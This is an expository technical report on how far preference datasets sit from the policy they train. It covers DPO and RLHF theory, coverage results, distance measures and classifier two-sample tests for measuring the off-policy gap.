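# Measuring how far preference data sits from the policy it is meant to train

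## What is preference data, and when is it off-policy?

Preference data consists of prompts to a language model, each with two responses and a label that marks one as better. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use this data after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, to steer the model towards answers that people want. The label is only relative, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a model can learn from the comparison even when both responses are correct or both are wrong.

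The model in training need not have written either response. Other language models wrote most of the text in the widely used public datasets, and people wrote some of it. Data of this kind is "off-policy". A policy, in reinforcement learning, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey, spell out why a language model counts as one: given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every response $y$, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

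$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The off-policy gap is the difference between the policy's distribution over responses and the dataset's. We can only learn from experiments whether a large gap leads to poor training, and those experiments need a definition of the gap that two people could apply and get the same number.

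### From two responses to a training update

For example, suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B claims that the sky reflects the sea. A labeller, either a person or another language model, marks A as chosen. How the pair is used depends on the training method.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarises the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good example responses. In the second, the SFT model writes pairs of responses, labellers compare them, and developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers usually relate these numbers to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, under which A beats B with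 probability $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the probability of the label "A is better" is about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the labels.

In the third phase A and B drop out. The policy writes a new response to the prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts probability towards responses that score well. The objective is

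$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the responses used for the final updates come from the policy itself, regardless of who wrote A and B.

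Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the third phase and with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \rho^*(y)\big), \qquad \rho^*(y) = \pi^*(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

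$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \log \rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is an average over its pairs, $y_c$ is the chosen response, and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is a response's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the reference policy. Its logarithm, the log-ratio $\log \rho_\theta(y)$, measures how far training has raised the response's probability above its value under the reference policy. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close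 to the reference. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, scaled by $\beta$, into the probability that the policy, treated as a reward model, assigns to the preference label.

At the start the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss on the pair is 0.69. Suppose that after some updates the log-ratio is +2 for A and −3 for B, with $\beta = 0.1$. Then $\beta$ times the difference is 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. Each update pushes A up and B down, with a weight that shrinks as the policy gets the order right (0.5 at the start, 0.38 now). The loss depends only on this difference, so log-ratios of −2 and −7 would give the same loss even though both responses would be less likely than at the start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that in practice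 both often do become less likely.

This loss takes every response from $\mathcal{D}$ and none from $\pi_\theta$. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on text from another source, whereas in RLHF that text affects the policy through a reward model.

### Who wrote the responses

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues outline a recipe in which the reference policy generates both responses, but they note that developers would rather reuse public datasets. They used the SFT model behind a dataset as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ when it was available. Otherwise, they fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used that, to reduce the mismatch between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the policy that generated the data.

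HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known dataset that comes mostly from one model family. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when trying to provoke bad behaviour. Models with 52 billion parameters wrote nearly all the responses. The base part has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from a single model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of good dialogue. For another 54,000 comparisons, a preference model first picked the best of several samples, usually 16. The last 22,000 came from a series of RLHF-trained models that Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

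*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, takes its responses from a pool of 17 models, including GPT-4, Bard, several sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, Falcon and Pythia. Four models, chosen at random, answered each of 63,967 instructions, and GPT-4 scored the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A common way to turn these scores into pairs is to take the top response as chosen and a random lower one as rejected. If LLaMA2-7B-Chat is trained on this dataset, only roughly one response in seventeen is its own. Even those are not quite what it would write without the guiding principle that was added to the system prompt to vary the answers.

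Other datasets fall between these. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classes BeaverTails, a safety dataset written by one 7B model, as single-model and Chatbot Arena, which uses 20 models, as multi-model. It also describes orca_dpo_pairs, in which GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and LLaMA-13B every rejected one. According to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), OpenAI's summarisation data holds 92,000 comparisons, often between summaries from different policies. In the Stanford Human Preferences data, people wrote both responses in each pair, and the labels come from votes on comments. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) contrasts this dataset with HH-RLHF on who wrote the responses.

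Recent open models deliberately mix data sources. For prompts carried over from its SFT stage, *Tulu 3* (2024) reports 96,911 off-policy and 19,444 on-policy pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses pairs in which the chosen response comes from a large model (Qwen3-32B) and the rejected one from a small model (Qwen3-0.6B), and adds pairs judged by a GPT model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 mix contains 125,000 of the Qwen pairs, 125,000 GPT-judged pairs from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), having a model judge responses from a pool of models was still the typical design for DPO in October 2026.

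The labels also have problems unrelated to where the responses came from. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) rescored five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model's scores matched the chosen label in only 70–80% of pairs, though some of the mismatches may be the reward model's errors.

### On-policy and online

"Off-policy" and "offline" are often confused. Zhao and colleagues call data on-policy if the responses come from the current model and off-policy if they come from somewhere else. They call data online if it keeps arriving during training and offline if it stays fixed. If a developer bought new comparisons of responses from a rival's model every week during training, that data would be online and off-policy.

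The literature uses these terms more loosely. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds no agreed definition of online and offline, and notes that some researchers call RLHF offline because its reward model never changes. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning, so a fixed dataset can never be on-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) counts pairs as on-policy if they come from the model being trained or a recent checkpoint of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an even looser usage, in which data from a model in the same family also counts.

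The definitions classify a common case differently. A developer takes an SFT model, samples two responses to each of 10,000 prompts, has a reward model label them, and runs DPO on the result. Before the first update, the policy is the SFT model, so the data is exactly on-policy. Training then changes the policy while the data stays fixed, and the final distance between the policy and the SFT model depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of steps. The dataset was offline throughout, but it became less on-policy as training went on, so a measured distance would describe it better than a yes-or-no label.

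Sampling new responses during training limits the drift. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) distinguishes purely on-policy training, which samples from the latest policy and updates it immediately, from "batched on-policy" training, which alternates between collecting a dataset-sized batch and training on it for a while. Anthropic's weekly updates resembled batched on-policy training. Even PPO is not purely on-policy in this sense. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out that PPO can use one response for several updates, and that it filters responses by the ratio of their current probability to their probability when sampled, to avoid learning from ones that have become too off-policy.

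In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use one loss, a relative of DPO called IPO, with responses drawn from a sampling distribution $\mu$. The algorithm is offline if $\mu$ is a fixed dataset, and online and on-policy if $\mu = \pi_\theta$. The loss and its hyperparameters are the same in both cases.

### Two ways to measure a difference between distributions

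Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_{E} |P(E) - Q(E)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Total variation runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same response. Suppose 90% of a dataset's responses contain bullet points and 50% of the policy's do. On that feature alone, the total variation is 0.4. Over whole responses it is at least 0.4, because it is the maximum difference in probability over all events, and "contains bullet points" is only one of them. Curci and colleagues use the same difference in rates for yes/no features, but they compare the model that writes the chosen responses with the model that writes the rejected ones, rather than the dataset with the policy.

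KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, over samples from the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right]$$

In the bullet-point example, the KL divergence with the policy first is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$, using natural logarithms. With the dataset first, it is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. The gap between the two directions can be much larger. If every response in the dataset had bullet points, KL from policy to dataset would be infinite, because the policy sometimes writes responses without them and the dataset would contain none. KL in the other direction would be 0.69, and total variation would be 0.5.

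### Defining the off-policy gap

Write $\mu(\cdot \mid x)$ for the distribution of the dataset's responses to prompt $x$, and $D$ for a distance such as total variation. The gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D\big(\mu(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

This is still ambiguous until someone says which policy $\pi$ is, which responses $\mu$ covers, and which prompts go into the average.

The gap can be measured to the starting, current or final policy. Only the starting gap can be measured before training, so only it could serve as a forecast. The current gap changes with every update. In the example where the SFT model wrote its own training data, the starting gap is zero and the current gap, measured by KL with the policy first, is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The RLHF penalty uses the same quantity, and Tang and colleagues use it to measure how much optimization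 an algorithm has done.

A preference dataset has a chosen side and a rejected side, and labelling gives them different distributions even when the policy wrote both. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly half the time. It writes two answers, and the labeller prefers a correct one whenever there is one. The chosen answer is then correct 75% of the time and the rejected one 25%. The pooled responses match the policy, but each side alone is at a total variation distance of 0.25 from it on correctness. Measuring only the chosen responses would therefore show a gap even though the data is on-policy by construction.

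Prompts need the most care in practice. If the dataset's responses answer coding questions and the policy's samples answer requests for recipes, any test will find a huge difference, but it will be due to topic. Both sets should answer the same prompts, and the comparison should keep each response together with its prompt. Curci and colleagues show that averaging over prompts can hide a difference between two generating models. It can also hide a difference between a dataset and a policy. For example, if 80% of the dataset's mathematics answers use bullet points against 40% of the policy's, and the figures for chat are 20% and 60%, then with equal numbers of mathematics and chat answers both overall rates are 50%. The overall gap is zero, although the gap within each domain is 40 percentage points.

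In this report, "off-policy gap" without a qualifier means the distance from the starting policy to the pooled chosen and rejected responses on the same prompts. The gap depends on both the dataset and the model, so HH-RLHF was partly on-policy for Anthropic in 2022 but is off-policy for anyone who trains a Qwen model on it today. The gap doesn't measure quality, because expert answers and gibberish can be equally far from a policy. It also doesn't determine how much the chosen and rejected responses in a pair differ from each other, or the data's coverage, meaning how fully it includes the responses that the policy might produce.

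Neither distance can be calculated directly from a dataset, because people's comments, text from a closed model, and text from a pool of models that nobody recorded all come without probabilities. But a developer has samples from both distributions, which are enough for a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution.

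## Why would it matter who wrote the responses?

It wouldn't matter in an ideal case, where labelled pairs are unlimited, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can represent any distribution over responses, and the data include every response. DPO then has the same optimum whoever wrote the responses.

Splitting the loss by pair shows why. Let $p^*(y \succ y')$ be the probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $p_\theta(y \succ y') = \sigma(\beta(\log\rho_\theta(y) - \log\rho_\theta(y')))$ be the probability that the policy implies. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that minimizing the DPO loss amounts to minimizing

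$$\sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y')\big)$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$. Each KL term is zero if the two probabilities agree and positive if they don't. The source of the responses affects only the weights $n_{y,y'}$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ makes every term zero, so it minimizes the sum whatever the weights are. It is also the only minimizer, as long as the comparisons link all the responses directly or through others, because matching the preferences fixes the ratio of any two probabilities and the probabilities must sum to one.

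Suppose there are three possible responses, with rewards $\log 4$, $\log 2$ and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and $\beta = 1$. Labellers prefer the best response to the middle one two times in three, and to the worst one four times in five. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities are in the ratio 4:2:1, whether 90% of the comparisons involve the best response or only 10% do.

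*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF's reward model learned from the original dataset, so having it score fresh responses can't add information about what people prefer. The paper proves that RLHF and offline training end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and optimization is exact. But in a summarization experiment with the same starting model, loss and hyperparameters, DPO on fresh samples from the policy clearly beat DPO on the original pairs. At least one of the proof's assumptions must therefore fail in practice by enough to affect the result.

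### Labels, capacity and sample size

The derivation assumes that a label depends on the two responses and not on who wrote them. In orca_dpo_pairs, GPT-4's response is always the chosen one. Pan and colleagues work out what DPO learns if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

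Here the sources determine the optimum even with unlimited data. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that GPT-4 is three times as likely to write as LLaMA-13B is has its probability multiplied by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, before normalization. This happens whether the response is better or is just formatted the way GPT-4 tends to format.

The source of the responses also matters because a real model has limited capacity. It has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it generally can't bring every KL term to zero, and the weights on those terms determine which comparisons it fits best. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives responses A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so B is best. The reference policy ($\theta = 0$) gives all three equal probability,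 and $\beta$ is 10. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, the loss is lowest near $\theta = 0.1$, where A's probability rises to 37%, B's falls to 30%, and the expected reward drops from 2 to 1.97. If the pairs come from the reference policy instead, all three comparisons are equally common, the loss is lowest near $\theta = -0.04$, and B's probability rises to 35%. In both cases the labels are correct and unlimited, and the reference policy covers every response.

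On-policy data doesn't always fix this. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF finds the best policy the model can represent, while DPO may not. They also construct an example in which sampling online doesn't improve DPO's result. If the reward model is the more limited of the two, DPO can outperform RLHF.

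Finite data causes a different problem. Many public datasets have one label per pair, so the observed preference is always 100%. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that the exact minimizer of the DPO loss then doesn't depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. The loss keeps falling as the chosen log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one. In practice, early stopping and similar limits on training keep the policy near the reference.

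The source of the data also affects how many pairs a developer needs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that are linear in a set of features. In the worst case, the error of any offline method shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $C$ measures how poorly the sampling policy covers the target. An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO draws a new batch after each update. If the batches are large enough, each update produces a policy that covers the target better, which makes the next batch more informative, and the total falls to about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ pairs. For an error of 0.01, that is about $5C$ pairs, compared with $10{,}000C$ offline. But this result assumes that every new batch is labeled with the true preferences,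 so it doesn't explain the gap that Swamy and colleagues found with a reward model trained on old data.

The choice of pairs can also change how fast gradient descent reaches the optimum. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024), uniform sampling shrinks the error by a constant factor at each step. Once the error is small, a sampler that also favours pairs whose responses have very different implied rewards under the current policy roughly squares the error at each step. The analysis puts both offline DPO and ordinary on-policy DPO in the slower group, so in this setting fresh responses alone do not speed up convergence.

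### What coverage requires

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, drop the assumption that the data include every response. They define global coverage as a bound on how much more often any policy could write a response than the data do. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\text{glo}}$$

where $\mu$ is again the dataset's distribution. Local coverage places a bound $C_{\varepsilon}$ on the same ratio, but only for policies with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon$, averaged over prompts. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, while for online RLHF local coverage is enough.

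Their counterexample again has three responses, A, B and C, but now the reference policy never writes C. The optimal policy never writes C either, because the KL penalty would be infinite. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy whose implied rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low gives each of them $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$ times its optimal probability, and the other 9.5% goes to C. Its DPO loss is exactly as low as at the optimum, because the two errors cancel when one log-ratio is subtracted from the other, and because the data contain no C, the loss does not penalize the probability given to C. The policy's true objective, reward minus the KL penalty, is minus infinity.

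RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty rises if the policy starts writing C. Reward models also give bounded scores in practice, since developers clip or normalize them. If every score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, no policy can beat the reference policy's average score by more than $2R'$. The trained policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference, which has no penalty, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R'/\beta$. The data therefore only needs to cover policies within that limit. Song and colleagues bound how far each method falls short of the optimum. The bound is proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$ for DPO and $C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$ for RLHF, where $\varepsilon_r$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the data.

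In these proofs, the dataset's responses come from the reference policy, so $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the off-policy gap starts at zero. The separation between DPO and RLHF arises as the policy moves away from the fixed data. This would happen even if the model had written the data itself, so the separation gives no direct reason to think that another model's responses are worse.

Global coverage is also impractical for language. It must hold even for policies that always write one particular response, so every response needs a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$ in the data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least that large. A bound that large doesn't help predict when DPO will work, and DPO often does. Local coverage can also be hard to satisfy, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because a policy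 within a modest KL divergence of the reference can still give some responses an enormously higher probability.

DPO works anyway partly because a language model doesn't learn about each response separately. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response absent from the data, but this can only be an idealization, since updating shared parameters also changes the probabilities of such responses. Song and colleagues give an example with linear features in which DPO correctly raises the probability of the best response although the dataset doesn't contain it. Kim and colleagues therefore measure coverage on features of the responses, and their coefficient can be far below the largest probability ratio. Gopalan and colleagues say it is unclear whether DPO would ever output the policy in the three-response counterexample, even though that policy has a low loss.

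Experiments by Song and colleagues give the theory some practical support. Their method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), keeps DPO's offline pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled samples from the policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and the KL divergence from the reference was 49 instead of 69. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled win rate (corrected for judges' preference for longer answers) on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. Both methods used the same pairs and labels, so in these tests part of DPO's weakness came from the missing penalty rather than from who wrote the responses.

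*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) shows that offline training doesn't need global coverage. The paper changes one line of the DPO loss to penalize large probability ratios more heavily. The new method is guaranteed to compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. The paper also replaces the largest ratio with the average, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, so a few rare responses have less effect.

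Swamy and colleagues doubt that coverage explains the whole gap between online and offline training. Adding the KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and some methods without an explicit penalty do well on benchmarks. In their experiment, the gap remained even though the online and offline runs used the same regularizer. They suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model learns more easily from the same pairs than a policy does.

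### Coverage is not distance

A dataset can be close to the policy and still cover it badly. Suppose a dataset matches the policy except that it lacks one kind of response that makes up 1% of the policy's responses. Total variation is 0.01, but the coverage ratio is infinite. If the missing responses are refusals of harmful requests, the dataset provides no direct evidence about refusals for DPO to train on, and their probability will depend on side effects of updates on other responses.

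Total variation can also be large when the coverage ratio is small. Suppose 10% of a dataset's responses are sampled from the policy and 90% are text the policy would never generate. Total variation is 0.9, but the coverage ratio is only 10, because everything the policy generates appears in the data at a tenth of its usual frequency.

| | Data missing 1% of the policy's output | Data with 10% policy samples |
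|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Largest ratio of policy to data probability | infinite | 10 |
| KL, policy first | infinite | 2.3 |
| KL, data first | 0.01 | infinite |

KL with the policy first agrees with coverage here only because the missing responses never appear in the data. If one in a hundred million responses in the data were of that kind, the coverage ratio would be a million, but KL with the policy first would be 0.13. KL would be small because it averages the log ratio over the policy's samples, and only 1% of them are affected.

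A measured distance could therefore be misleadingly small or large. Comparing 500 policy responses with 500 from the dataset that lacks refusals would involve only about five refusals, so it might well show no difference. The diluted dataset would look very far from the policy, even though the policy could have written about 10,000 of every 100,000 responses in it. The other 90,000 would do more harm to a model with limited capacity, which has to trade off fitting them against fitting the useful ones.

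*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difference between average fit and coverage in pretraining. Cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to text, can be a poor predictor of how well the model does after further training. Coverage, the probability that the model gives to high-quality responses, is necessary and sufficient for that training to succeed. Coverage in this sense is a property of a model's output, not of a preference dataset.

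### Do improbable responses get a vanishing update?

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, offer a more direct reason to care who wrote the responses. They argue that DPO can't learn a chosen response that is very improbable under the reference policy. The argument depends on the gradient of the DPO loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,w\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log\rho_\theta(y_c) - \log\rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\big]$$

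$$w = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_r) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_c)\big)$$

At the first step, $w$ is 0.5 for every pair, however improbable the responses are, as in the blue-sky example. Yang and colleagues accept this, but argue that a single update raises the log-ratio of an improbable chosen response so much that $w$ falls towards zero, while the response remains too improbable for the model ever to write it.

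A chosen response of 100 tokens with a typical token probability of 5% has a total log-probability of about −300. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising that total by 30 while the rejected response's log-probability stays the same cuts $w$ from 0.5 to 0.05, but raises the typical token probability only to 6.7%. The pair now has little weight in training, as if the policy had nearly learned it, yet what the policy writes has hardly changed. If the typical token probability had started at 61%, the same rise would have brought it to 82%. The weight falls equally in both cases because it depends on the change in log-probability since the start of training, not on the starting value. Improbable tokens do make this change sooner, since raising a token's score in the model's output layer increases its log-probability faster when its probability is low.

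Yang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the policy can never learn a response whose reference probability approaches zero, because giving it positive probability would make the KL divergence approach infinity. But a language model gives every response some positive probability, so the penalty is finite. Raising one response from $e^{-300}$ to 1% would add about 2.9 to the KL divergence. It also makes more sense to consider kinds of response than single responses, because even a typical 100-token response from the policy itself may have a probability near $e^{-50}$. At the optimum, with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a kind of response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A style that the reference policy uses once in 22,000 responses can therefore become as common as all others together, but one that it uses once in a billion will stay very rare. This limit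 comes from the objective and applies to RLHF as much as to DPO.

Yang and colleagues tested their idea on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that don't match the image. The model wrote responses to 4,800 prompts, and GPT-4V corrected them with as few changes as possible. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses and on reference answers from an existing dataset, and used the result as the new reference policy. This moved the policy towards the data, which made the preferred responses more probable under it. The table gives the percentage of responses with hallucinations on two benchmarks.

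| Model and benchmark | Before training | DPO only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AMBER | 34.7 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 11.6 |
| 13B, AMBER | 31.8 | 27.5 | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| 7B, Object HalBench | 55.7 | 23.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 |
| 13B, Object HalBench | 51.0 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 16.3 |

Fine-tuning followed by DPO gave the best result in every row, though some detail was lost. The 7B model's descriptions on AMBER covered 47.9% of the objects in the images, down from 51.6%. DPO without the fine-tuning also reduced hallucinations in every row, so the model learned something from responses that were supposed to be impossible to learn from. In three of the four rows, DPO cut hallucinations by more percentage points when it started from the original model than when it started from the fine-tuned one. But in three of the four, it removed a larger share of the remaining hallucinations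 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also gave the model extra supervised training on correct answers, which by itself cut hallucinations by between a third and a half. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the final gain came from making the pairs on-policy.

They also checked 200 responses that GPT-4V had revised heavily, and found that DPO from the original model barely changed their probabilities. This fits the idea of a vanishing update, but it isn't good evidence that improbable responses were the obstacle, because DPO made small changes from either starting point. For the 7B model, DPO moved the policy by an average KL divergence of 0.039 per token from the original model, and only 0.025 from the fine-tuned one, where the preferred responses were no longer so improbable. Fine-tuning alone had moved it by 0.276, at a learning rate that started twenty times higher than the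 one for the DPO stage that followed.

Yang and colleagues also compare published methods. The untrained 7B model had a hallucination rate of 34.7% on AMBER. RLAIF-V, in which the model being trained writes both responses, lowered it to 16.2%. POVID and HALVA, which make the rejected responses by inserting errors into correct answers, lowered it only to 34.3% and 32.2%. These results fit the idea that on-policy data helps, but the methods also differ in their prompts, labellers and losses. In addition, the errors that POVID and HALVA insert aren't the ones the model tends to make, so training against them does little to reduce the model's own errors, however probable the chosen response is.

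## How does a classifier measure the gap?

In a classifier two-sample test (C2ST), a developer trains a classifier to tell which of two sources a response came from, then checks its accuracy on responses it did not see in training. If the two sources have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance, so an accuracy clearly above 50% is evidence that they differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, work out the statistics of the test for any kind of data. For a preference dataset, the steps are:

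1. Take a random set of the dataset's prompts with both responses to each, and drop the preference labels. Sample two responses to each of the same prompts from the starting policy.
2. Label the dataset's responses 1 and the policy's responses 0.
3. Put all the responses to most of the prompts, say 80%, in a training set, and the responses to the other prompts in a test set.
4. Train a classifier that takes a prompt and one response and estimates the probability that the response came from the dataset.
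5. On the test set, guess "dataset" whenever the estimate is above 1/2. The share of correct guesses is the test statistic.
6. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least this high if the two distributions were the same.

Dropping the preference labels matters because a classifier trained to tell chosen from rejected responses would measure how the two responses in a pair differ, not how far they are from the policy.

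If the distributions are the same, each guess is right with probability 1/2. The accuracy on $n$ test responses is then roughly normal, with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$. On 1,000 responses, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab split the pooled examples into training and test sets at random. Preference data needs to be split by prompt, because otherwise a classifier can learn to recognize topics instead of differences between the sources. Suppose each prompt has one response from each source. If the dataset's answer about sourdough is in the training set and the policy's is in the test set, a classifier that has learned to associate sourdough with the dataset will get the policy's answer wrong, and overall accuracy can fall below 50%. If the dataset has several similar answers to the same prompt, this memorization can raise accuracy instead.

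*System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports the first effect in a classifier that identifies which of four AI systems produced a group of answers from how the answers recommend brands. Accuracy was 53.5% with a random split and 66.5% when groups about the same industry, or about gifts for the same kind of recipient (such as a wife or a son), were kept together in the split. Groups about the same industry resembled each other more than groups from the same system did, so the random split led the classifier to the wrong label.

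The p-value is also harder to compute when responses share a prompt. If each prompt has one response from each source, a classifier that gives both the same label gets exactly one right, while a classifier that gives them different labels gets both right or both wrong. The variance of the accuracy can therefore be anything from zero to twice $1/(4n)$. A permutation test avoids this problem. The developer shuffles the source labels within each test prompt, recomputes the accuracy, repeats this a thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled accuracy is at least as high as the real one. Żatuchin used a version that takes more compute because it refits a simple classifier after each shuffle. In 200 refits on five systems, accuracy never exceeded 35.2%, compared with 98.1% with the real labels.

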